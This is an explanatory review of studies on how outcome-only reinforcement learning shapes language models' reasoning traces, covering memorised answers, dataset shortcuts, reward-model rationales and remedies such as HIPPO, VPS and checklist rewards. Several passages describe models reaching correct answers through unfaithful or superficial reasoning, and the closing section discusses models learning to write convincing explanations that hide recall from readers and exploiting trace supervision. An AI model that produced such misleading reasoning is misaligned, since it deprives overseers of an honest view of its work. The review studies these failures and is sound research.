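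A missing estimate makes a trace less informative but not false. Leaving it out may even be reasonable when a language model can't work out the number, since accurate win rates normally come from an engine's search. But in several examples the model also falsely claimed a forced checkmate in ten moves, and it sometimes gave nearly identical analysis for different moves.

The size of the decline depends on when the researchers measured it. They report that Qwen3-8B's win-rate error passed 90 points by step 200 of a 300-step run, so the 45.2 in the table must come from an earlier point or another run. The error reached 90 points by step 100 in the 4B model and by step 80 in the 1.7B model.

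Their results on GSM8K are more mixed. With Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO after SFT raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, and the share of correct calculations in the traces rose from 63.8% to 65.8%. The decline in step-level arithmetic that the abstract describes occurred only in the base version of the model, where the share fell from 66.9% to 61.8%.

Agreement between the trace and the final answer fell from 82.1% to 62.1% for Qwen3-0.6B. Since 76.0% of the answers were correct, at least 13.9% of the problems must have had a correct answer that didn't match the trace's conclusion. In some of these, the program may have failed to find the conclusion. The others resemble the whooping-cough trace, where the model gave the right answer after reasoning that supported a different one.

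### Superficial reasons for a correct choice

Reward models are another case of decline without memorised answers. A generative reward model compares two responses to a request, writes its reasons, and then chooses the better one. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models for this task with GRPO, rewarding them only when they agreed with the human choice.

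The researchers then compared the model's reasons with those of human experts. They split the expert's explanation into separate points and had another model match each one to at most one of the reward model's reasons. The resulting score, which they call rationale consistency, averages

$$\frac{\text{total matching score}}{\text{number of human reasons}}$$

over the test cases. If an expert gives four reasons and the model fully matches one and half matches another, the score is 1.5 / 4, or 0.375.

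In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred response B, partly because response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but it cited the emojis and clear labels, and it accepted B's statement that its advertisements were under 100 characters without checking. It matched none of the expert's four reasons. The larger o3 also chose B and matched three of them.

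Outcome-only training made the models' reasons less like the experts'. Rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on the main test set and from 0.239 to 0.168 on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. The share of reasons in which the models praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also report that the outcome-only model ended with a rationale reward about 24% lower than a model trained on both choices and reasons. A gap is unsurprising there, because the second model was trained directly on that reward. The drop from the original model is better evidence that the reasons got worse.

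Rationale consistency doesn't quite measure soundness either. A valid reason that the expert didn't mention gets no credit, and even the best models in the study scored only about 0.4. But the rise in one-sided praise shows that the model was making fewer real comparisons, not just finding different reasons from the experts.

### Stories with and without shortcuts

The clearest contrast between decline and improvement comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that simple rules could solve many questions in standard theory-of-mind datasets. Many questions in one dataset, ExploreToM, ask which room someone is in or thinks of. If the story mentions only one room, or strongly emphasises one, choosing that room is right 98% of the time. Combined with a rule that picks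 the last container mentioned, this rule answers 87% of all questions correctly.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on ExploreToM and separately on two datasets, OpenToM and ToMATO, in which they had found no such rules. The reward depended on the answer and the format. Language models then rated the traces from 0 to 10 for logical consistency and for faithfulness, which here means that the trace doesn't invent events or misrepresent the story.

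| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Logical consistency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM (has shortcuts) | 62.0 → 94.3 | 4.5 → 1.0 | 3.2 → 9.8 |
| OpenToM | 46.4 → 89.1 | 4.2 → 8.3 | 2.2 → 9.4 |
| ToMATO | 67.5 → 90.0 | 5.4 → 8.8 | 4.1 → 9.5 |

Accuracy rose sharply on all three datasets, but logical consistency fell to almost nothing on ExploreToM and improved greatly on the other two. If the judges were simply giving better marks to traces with correct answers, the ExploreToM score should have risen too.

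Faithfulness improved everywhere, including on ExploreToM. Zhong and colleagues consider the ExploreToM score meaningless, because a model using a shortcut needs only a few words and doesn't have to make anything up. This is reasonable, but someone who measured only faithfulness would have concluded that training on ExploreToM improved the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning on ExploreToM also lowered the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM, another theory-of-mind dataset, from 43.6% to 35.3%. Answer-only supervised fine-tuning on ExploreToM lowered it about as much, to 34.2%, so in this case the training method mattered less than the data.

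On the clean datasets, Zhong and colleagues checked whether the improved traces contained useful reasoning. They removed the final answer from each trace and gave the rest to the original model along with the question. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO. The traces contained information the original model could use, though the last line of some may have revealed the answer. In about 15% of its errors, the trained model reasoned correctly but then chose the wrong option.

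This is good evidence that outcome-only training can improve reasoning. The comparison is an imperfect test of shortcuts because the datasets also contain different kinds of stories and questions. A cleaner test would add a shortcut to OpenToM and leave everything else the same.

### When flawed reasoning earns the reward

Applying the odds calculation to sound and flawed traces, instead of reasoning and recall, helps explain why results differ so much. Keeping only correct responses favours whichever kind of trace more often ends in a correct answer. In the next table, 40% of traces are sound at the start, and 90% of those lead to the correct answer.

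| Flawed traces with a correct answer | Typical case | Sound traces after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mathematics with many possible answers | 86% |
| 50% | A choice between two options | 55% |
| 95% | A memorised answer or a very reliable rule | 39% |

In ordinary mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards sound steps. Uesato and colleagues found evidence of this link on GSM8K. They trained a reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer-correctness labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising good steps was apparently easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. They warn that the link may be weaker outside mathematics.

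The calculation also fits the theory of mind results, where a simple rule let flawed reasoning succeed often on one dataset but not on the others. It doesn't fully explain the reward model results, because a guess between two responses is right only half the time, and careful comparison should do better. But Wang, Liu and colleagues found that models trained with and without a reward for good reasons earned almost the same outcome reward during training, so superficial reasons must have worked about as well as careful ones. When that happens, the outcome reward gives sound reasoning no advantage, and training on other examples can make the traces more or less sound.

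Much the same may be true in chess. A model that can choose a good move without stating accurate win rates loses no reward by leaving them out. Memorised answers are one way for unsound reasoning to succeed, but in several of these experiments the written reasoning became less sound even without memorised answers.

| Experiment | Were answers memorised? | Soundness after outcome-only reinforcement learning |
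|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, medicine | Yes, SFT taught them deliberately | Fell |
| Mang and colleagues, mathematics | Possibly, in pretraining | No comparison with the earlier model |
| Kim and colleagues, chess | No sign of it | Fell, partly through omissions |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, reward models | No sign of it | Fell |
| Zhong and colleagues, ExploreToM | No, a simple rule was enough | Logic fell |
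| Zhong and colleagues, OpenToM and ToMATO | No sign of it | Rose |
| Uesato and colleagues, GSM8K after SFT | No sign of it | Little change |

### Starting points, length limits and judges

SFT can produce high-quality traces, as it did in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The chess models that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned followed their own estimates more than 92% of the time before reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the researchers also ran GRPO without SFT. That model ended with 68.1% of its calculations correct and 64.7% agreement between trace and answer, compared with 65.8% and 62.1% for the model that had SFT first. Outcome-only training led to similar traces from both starting points, so the drop in agreement partly reflects how high agreement was after SFT.

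In chess, too, the decline was small without SFT. Three language models rated traces from 1 to 5. By the most accurate checkpoint, the average rating had fallen from 2.61 to 2.58 for Qwen3-8B and from 2.41 to 2.27 for the Llama model. The starting point can't explain everything, though, since the theory-of-mind models began with similar logic scores and then moved in opposite directions.

A length limit can favour jumping straight to the answer, because a sound solution that runs past the limit gets no reward. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on chess without SFT, using three different limits. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model often listed legal moves at length without analysing them. With 1,024, it settled on traces of about 200 tokens and reached similar accuracy. With 512, training did not converge.

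In the run with the highest limit, traces of 256 to 512 tokens led to the right move 86% of the time, compared with 27% for those over 1,024. The researchers interpret the long traces as a sign of confusion. But harder positions could produce both longer traces and more mistakes, so a fair comparison would need positions of equal difficulty.

The choice of judge also matters, because even a fairly accurate one can make reasoning look better than it is when a measure needs only one success in many attempts. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the reasoning and found that it agreed well with human experts (F1 score of 0.90). But suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem ten times in 1,024 attempts, always through flawed reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of flawed solutions. The chance that it accepts at least one is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and the problem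 would then count as soundly solved.

These differences may also have contributed to the fall in judged quality that Lin and colleagues found on MedQA. Their models had memorised answers, but they also chose among a few options and started from SFT that included good rationales, and the 7B model was trained under a limit of 2,048 tokens.

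## Changes to data and rewards that discourage the shortcut

Training with a correctness reward makes recall more common when recall is right more often than reasoning on the training problems. Developers can counter this by choosing problems the model can't recall, making worked reasoning more common, rewarding something besides the final answer, or making the model forget the answers it has memorised. Researchers designed several of these methods to fix other failures, such as careless reasoning or a lack of successful attempts, so the results don't always carry over to memorised answers.

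### Choosing the problems

The most direct measure is to keep SFT prompts out of reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes such a rule for the reasoning stage of reinforcement learning, which used 3,995 problems that had not appeared in the preceding SFT stage. Applying the rule takes little work beyond a search for duplicates, though an exact-text search misses reworded problems.

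The rule also doesn't cover pretraining data. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains whose pretraining data already included mathematical SFT data. The developers repeated some datasets up to four times. A problem missing from such a model's SFT set may still have appeared in its pretraining data.

Lin and colleagues object that strict separation from all earlier data is impractical and wastes good problems. They are probably right about pretraining, but SFT data are easier to control. A developer with 5,000 problems could use half for SFT and half for reinforcement learning. Splitting the problems might reduce accuracy more than the overlap does, but we can't tell from their experiment, which has no run on problems left out of SFT.

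A second filter removes problems that a model can guess. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports that it had a model guess the answer to each problem eight times without reasoning, and discarded the problem if any guess was right. If each guess is right with probability $d$, the filter removes the problem with probability $1-(1-d)^8$. The company also left out multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

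| Source of the immediate answer | Chance that one guess is right | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised answer | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Luck among four options | 25% | 90% |
| Luck among ten plausible numbers | 10% | 57% |
| Luck among the whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

This filter would also catch memorised answers if developers run it on the fine-tuned model just before reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues filtered earlier and for a different purpose. They dropped problems that the original model solved in more than half its attempts before teaching the model the answers. A guessing filter after SFT would have removed many of the problems they later used. The filter would also remove the lettuce problem if the model could do the arithmetic without writing it out, but such a model has little to learn from that problem.

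Kojic and colleagues filter the SFT data instead. They trained two versions of Mellum 2 from the same mix of conversations, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. They discarded any written reasoning when training the first version, and excluded every conversation without a reasoning trace when training the second. The second rule would have excluded 80% of the SFT problems in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

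Such strictness isn't always necessary. When Tsilivis and colleagues removed the working from 95% of their GSM8K examples, reinforcement learning still made the model write out its working again. But that recovery depended on short answers being less accurate than worked ones, which may not hold once a model has memorised the answers.

### A few worked solutions before reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues tested how much supervised fine-tuning on rationales a model needs before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They chose the eight puzzle tasks on which outcome-only training had left the written reasoning almost useless. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote solutions as if teaching a student, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in those solutions, leaving out the final answers. They then ran the usual RLVR.

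The table gives approximate results at the end of training. CIR measures how much the answer depends on the trace, and SR measures whether another model can get the answer from the trace without the question.

| Worked solutions in SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without SFT and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger SFT datasets. On a task where the model had to edit a grid of numbers, it began writing out the intermediate grids instead of restating the instructions. The stronger model's solutions may also have taught the smaller one how to do the tasks, so the gain in accuracy may not come only from a habit of reasoning.

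A few hundred solutions from a stronger model are easy to obtain, but they may not be enough when other training examples teach recall. Lin and colleagues included rationales for 20% of about 5,000 problems. That is roughly 1,000 rationales, twice as many as in Yu and colleagues' largest set, yet the traces from Lin and colleagues' model still got worse during reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues saw the same decline after using 10,000 worked chess analyses. SFT on rationales teaches the model some reasoning that reinforcement learning can build on, but an outcome reward can still reinforce something else.

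### Hints during reinforcement learning

Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, use rationales during reinforcement learning, as hints. Their method, RGPO, deals with problems on which every rollout fails, so that GRPO has nothing to learn from. It divides each reference solution into $N$ pieces and works as follows:

1. The model first attempts every problem without help.
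2. If all its attempts at a problem fail, the next pass through the data reveals one more piece of the solution. If at least one succeeds, the next pass hides one piece.
3. When there is a hint, the model makes both unaided and hinted attempts.
4. If a hinted attempt earns more than every unaided one, the model is fine-tuned to produce that response from the original prompt, without the hint.

Suppose an unaided attempt succeeds 2% of the time and a hinted one 30% of the time. Eight unaided attempts include at least one success about 15% of the time, while four unaided and four hinted attempts together include at least one about 78% of the time.

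Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics with four unaided and four hinted attempts per problem. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 16.1% before training, 19.7% with GRPO and 26.8% with RGPO. On three broader tests, the average stayed at 28.3% with GRPO and rose to 32.2% with RGPO. RGPO used written solutions that GRPO did not, so part of the difference comes from the extra data.

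They also demonstrate an answer shortcut in a simulation with artificial problems. When they always showed the model the full solution, including the answer, it learned to copy the answer, and its accuracy on hard problems fell to the chance level of 1% when they took the solution away. RGPO reached 99.5% on the same problems. A real language model that was always given the full hint also earned high rewards in training with responses only a few tokens long, and did poorly without the hint.

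RGPO would do little about answers the model has already memorised. It counts a recalled answer as a success and so withdraws its hints, and a hinted attempt can't earn more reward than a correct unaided one. RGPO therefore reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on memorised problems.

### HIPPO and its derivation

Lin and colleagues designed Hint-Injected Pairwise Policy Optimization (HIPPO) to discourage memorised answers. It also gives the model hints, but uses the hinted traces as examples of what to avoid.

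The derivation starts with two distributions over traces $z$ for a question $x$. One is the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. The other is a hypothetical model, $\pi_C$, that relies on remembered answers. Lin and colleagues want the first to differ from the second, which suggests maximising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_C)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(z\mid x)-\log \pi_C(z\mid x)\big).$$

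This objective adds up one term per token, so its noise grows with the length of the trace. It also has no upper limit, so a model could raise it indefinitely by writing strange text that $\pi_C$ would almost never produce.

Lin and colleagues therefore look for a bounded quantity that the divergence must exceed. Pinsker's inequality provides one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_C)\ge 2\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_C)^2.$$

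The total variation distance, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, equals the largest gap in average score that any scoring function with values between 0 and 1 can produce between the two distributions. Any particular scoring function $T$ therefore gives a lower bound. If its average score is $m_\theta$ for traces from the model in training and $m_C$ for traces from the hypothetical one, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_C)\ge 2\,(m_\theta-m_C)^2.$$

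For $T(z)$, they take the chance that a judge prefers $z$ to a random trace from $\pi_C$. Two traces from $\pi_C$ each win half the time on average, so $m_C$ is 1/2. The other average, $m_\theta$, is the win rate of the model in training. If we call it $w$, the bound becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_C)\ge 2\left(w-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The lower bound on the divergence rises as the win rate rises above one half, but it is weak. A win rate of 80% ensures a divergence of only 0.18, and a perfect win rate ensures 0.5. The bound also holds for any judge that treats the two traces symmetrically, including one that simply chooses the longer trace. It therefore justifies a reward based on comparisons, but what the model learns depends on how the judge chooses between traces.

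Nobody can sample from the hypothetical $\pi_C$, so Lin and colleagues replace it with the model itself, given the correct answer in its prompt. For each problem, HIPPO samples eight of these hinted traces alongside the ordinary rollouts. A 4-billion-parameter language model compares each correct ordinary rollout with the hinted traces, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. A rollout that wins more than half its comparisons gets an extra reward of 0.25, on top of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the format.

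With eight ordinary rollouts, that can mean making 128 judgments per problem and generating twice as many traces. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and suggest that a small trained classifier could eventually replace the judge.

### What an extra quarter point changes

Suppose the judge gives the bonus to every correct reasoned trace and to no recalled one. Reasoning then earns more than recall on average if

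$$1.25\,a_r>a_s,$$

where $a_r$ and $a_s$ are their accuracies. If recall is right 95% of the time, reasoning now needs an accuracy of 76% instead of 95%. A less reliable judge helps less. If 80% of correct reasoned traces and 30% of recalled ones earned the bonus, reasoning would need about 85%.

The bonus matters most when recall and reasoning are equally accurate. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, with six recalled answers and two reasoned ones, all correct, every advantage was zero. If only the reasoned traces earn the bonus, their summed advantage rises to +3.46, because GRPO magnifies small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. If one of the reasoned attempts is wrong, the sum is −1.60 with the bonus and −2.27 without it. HIPPO can therefore favour reasoning on problems the model can solve fairly reliably, but not on problems where its reasoning usually fails.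 Lin and colleagues deliberately chose problems their model seldom solved.

The judge also sees only the text, so if the model recalls 7 and writes a perfect derivation, the trace will probably win. HIPPO discourages recall only to the extent that recalled answers are accompanied by worse written derivations.

### Whether HIPPO's gains exceed the noise

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with HIPPO instead of standard reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 55.5% in mathematics and from 53.0% to 55.4% in medicine. The first five tests below are for the model trained on mathematics, and the last six are for the one trained on medicine.

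| Test | Standard reinforcement learning (%) | HIPPO (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 45.2 | 46.2 | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 68.2 | 69.3 | +1.1 |
| CARP-EN | 58.7 | 59.3 | +0.6 |
| TheoremQA | 42.4 | 44.1 | +1.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.4 | 58.8 | +3.4 |
| MedQA | 61.2 | 61.7 | +0.5 |
| MedMCQA | 55.1 | 57.0 | +1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 57.5 | 56.8 | −0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 74.5 | 75.0 | +0.5 |
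| GPQA, genetics | 25.0 | 32.8 | +7.8 |
| GPQA, molecular biology | 44.8 | 48.8 | +4.0 |

The two GPQA tests account for 84% of the total gain in medicine, and the average gain on the other four tests is 0.55 points. The GPQA tests are also small. Lin and colleagues sampled four responses per question, and their genetics scores are consistent with a test of 16 questions. In that case, the gain of 7.8 points would be five more correct responses out of 64. Even if we treat all 64 as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. On MATH-500, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, more than the gain of 1.1.

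HIPPO did better on ten of the eleven tests, but this is weaker evidence than ten wins in eleven independent comparisons. The tests in each subject use the same pair of trained models, so one lucky training run could raise several scores. The published tables give a single figure for each method and no measure of variation between runs.

Small design choices changed accuracy by more than the method's average gain. Using the raw win rate as the reward instead of a yes-or-no bonus gave 58.3% accuracy on MedQA, below the 61.2% from standard reinforcement learning. Three other ways of rewarding the trace gave lower average accuracy than standard reinforcement learning in both subjects: scoring each trace separately, comparing ordinary traces with one another, and letting the judge see a reference rationale.

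HIPPO's advantage in accuracy is therefore plausible but not established. Lin and colleagues also report better reasoning, again judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. That result is more relevant to the method's purpose than the accuracy scores are, but it doesn't show that the model recalls fewer answers. They used description length to diagnose recall after standard reinforcement learning, but their table of those results doesn't include HIPPO.

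With Qwen3-4B, HIPPO reached an average of 61.3% in mathematics, compared with 44.9% in the row labelled SFT. The row for standard reinforcement learning is missing, so the gain is hard to attribute to HIPPO. The trained model also scored 74.6% on MATH-500, below the 84.8% that its developers report for the original model with thinking turned off.

### Checking individual claims

Kim and colleagues avoid a language-model judge by checking claims with a program. Their method, verifiable process supervision (VPS), starts with SFT on traces in a fixed format, so that the program can find each claim. In chess, it compares claims about captures, checks, win rates and continuations with the rules and with Stockfish's analysis. Each kind of claim $k$ earns a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1, and the total reward is

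$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{accuracy}}+\lambda\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

During training, VPS keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of the score for each kind of claim and sets the weight $w_k$ in proportion to $\exp((1-\mu_k)/T)$, so kinds with lower averages get more weight. If $T$ is 0.5 and the model averages 0.9 on captures and 0.3 on win rates, the weights are about 0.23 and 0.77. A minimum weight keeps the easier claims from dropping out.

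The table compares outcome-only GRPO with VPS, both after SFT.

| Measure | Outcome-only GRPO | VPS |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B: best move (%) | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Average error in win rates (percentage points) | 45.2 | 21.8 |
| Move matches the highest stated win rate (%) | 72.1 | 97.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B: accuracy (%) | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Correct calculations in the trace (%) | 65.8 | 90.5 |
| Answer matches the trace's conclusion (%) | 62.1 | 88.9 |

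VPS made the traces much more accurate and consistent without lowering task accuracy. Some of the improvement in win-rate accuracy may come from the model omitting fewer win rates, since each omission counted as the largest possible error. Adaptive weights helped most after SFT on a million positions, where the win-rate error was 18.7 points, compared with 22.0 for fixed weights.

The drawback is that someone must first define the format, build the SFT traces and find a source of truth for each kind of claim. In chess, an engine can be that source, but few medical questions have anything comparable.

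A program also checks only what its designers thought to include. For GSM8K, VPS checks whether each calculation is right and whether the answer matches the conclusion. The unsound lettuce solution "8 − 6 = 2, 2 + 5 = 7" passes both checks because its arithmetic is correct and it ends in 7. The reward doesn't check whether a shopper would have a reason to subtract one amount from the other.

### Checklists of reasons

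A rubric, or checklist, can cover reasons that a program can't verify. Wang, Liu and colleagues used the human experts' lists of reasons as checklists for training reward models. The score depends on how many reasons match and on their order, so that important reasons should come first:

$$R_{\text{rationale}}=\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P@k\cdot I(k).$$

Here $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, $I(k)$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. If an expert gave four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match, the score is $(1+2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. If the second and third match instead, the score is about 0.29.

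The researchers multiply this score by the outcome reward, so a correct choice with no matching reasons earns no reward. This is much stricter than HIPPO's bonus, which leaves most of the reward in place when the reasoning is poor.

With the combined reward, agreement with the experts' reasons rose from 25% to 37%, whereas outcome-only training had lowered it. Accuracy was 3 points higher than with outcome-only training on the RM-Bench benchmark and 7 points higher on JudgeBench. The method needs human explanations, which can be expensive to collect reliably. For one creative-writing test set, the researchers started with 350 examples and kept only the 207 on which three annotators agreed.

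The results concern judgments between responses. A mathematics problem may also have several valid solutions that share few steps, so a checklist based on one could penalise the others.

### Rewarding dependence on the trace

Yu and colleagues used their two measures, SR and CIR, as rewards, which don't require worked solutions. They added one or the other to the outcome reward, and a weight of 1 worked best for each. To save computation, they measured CIR at intervals of a tenth of the trace instead of after every token.

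Both rewards preserved accuracy and improved the traces, and training on one measure usually improved the other. A model could try to raise SR by repeating the question in its trace, which would give the verifier all the information it needs. The researchers therefore tested a stricter version that deletes any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. On tasks where the original model almost never succeeded, neither reward reliably improved accuracy.

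Because the weight is 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns 1 point from SR, the same as a correct answer with an insufficient trace. Multiplying the two rewards, as Wang, Liu and colleagues do, would avoid this.

CIR is the only one of these rewards that directly penalises an answer the model already has before it reasons.

| Reward | What it measures | A recalled 7 with a perfect derivation |
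|---|---|---|
| HIPPO | Whether a judge prefers the trace to hinted ones | Probably earns the bonus |
| VPS | Whether the checked claims are true | Earns full marks |
| Checklist | Whether the reasons match an expert's | Earns high marks |
| SR | Whether the trace is enough to find the answer | Earns full marks |
| CIR | Whether the answer depends on the trace | Earns almost nothing |

CIR is higher when the model becomes confident later, so training on it could encourage a model to put irrelevant text before the decisive step. It would also penalise a capable model for solving the lettuce problem without writing out its reasoning. Yu and colleagues used generated puzzles, which can't show how the reward works on memorised answers.

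### Making the model forget

*Reasoning or Retrieval?*, the study that planted wrong answers, proposes a method called FARL, which combines reinforcement learning with unlearning (training that suppresses particular memories). FARL aims to weaken retrieval so that the reward is more likely to reinforce reasoning.

The odds calculation shows why this could work. In the earlier example with memorised answers, one round of keeping correct samples lowered the share of reasoning from 20% to 14%. If unlearning first cuts the accuracy of recall from 95% to 10%, the same round instead raises the share from 20% to 60%.

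The effect of unlearning may not last. The test questions that Kocyigit and Yildirim planted seemed almost forgotten until SFT or GRPO on similar problems revived them. Deliberate unlearning might be more durable than this ordinary forgetting, but a model that fails to recall an answer just before reinforcement learning may still retain it.

Unlearning also requires developers to know which answers the model has memorised, and some of those are worth keeping. A model can forget that Julie buys 7 pounds of lettuce without harm, but forgetting that Regan-Lowe medium grows the whooping-cough bacterium would make a medical model worse, because it can't work that fact out by reasoning.

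### The case against rewarding the trace

People also read traces to find out what a model is doing, and a reward for good traces can make them less useful for this. In the whooping-cough example, a reader could see that something was wrong because the stated diagnosis didn't support the answer. If training penalises such mismatches, the model can avoid the penalty either by reasoning better or by recalling the same answer and writing a more convincing explanation, which hides the problem from the reader.

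OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that graders do not see the reasoning trace. This cautious policy gives up any improvement that rewarding the trace might bring, to avoid training the model to write reasoning that pleases the grader.

Experiments on factual question answering suggest that little may sometimes be lost by not checking the reasoning trace. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards for long answers. One checked every claim in the trace, one ignored the trace, and one checked a summary that the model wrote after reasoning. Checking the whole trace improved results on Facts Grounding, which tests whether an answer sticks to a supplied document, but it worsened results on LongFact, which tests general knowledge, and took much more computation.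 The researchers suggest that the judge mistakenly counted tentative ideas as false claims, even when the model later corrected them.

They chose the summary method for their later experiments, but it had no consistent advantage over ignoring the trace. The table gives the percentage of responses in which every claim was correct.

| Model and test | Trace ignored | Summary checked |
|---|---|---|
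| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FactScore | 21.2 | 10.0 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FactScore | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 74.7 | 73.0 |

These tasks reward factual accuracy, so they don't measure whether the traces became less honest. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues, who found that supervising the trace could bring modest gains but also encourage models to exploit the supervision.

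The objection is strongest against HIPPO and similar methods, in which a language model judges how good the reasoning looks. It is weaker against VPS, because a false calculation fails the check however well the model presents it, though a model can still recall the answer and surround it with true claims. A reward for CIR depends on the model's behaviour rather than on how its reasoning looks, but a model can learn to delay its answer, and CIR would then no longer be useful for detecting recall.

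Training still changes the reasoning trace when the grader can't see it. In standard GRPO, every token in a successful rollout gets the same advantage, so a convenient but false explanation becomes more probable whenever it accompanies a correct answer. Changing the problems so that the model can't recall their answers avoids this without requiring anyone to score the trace.
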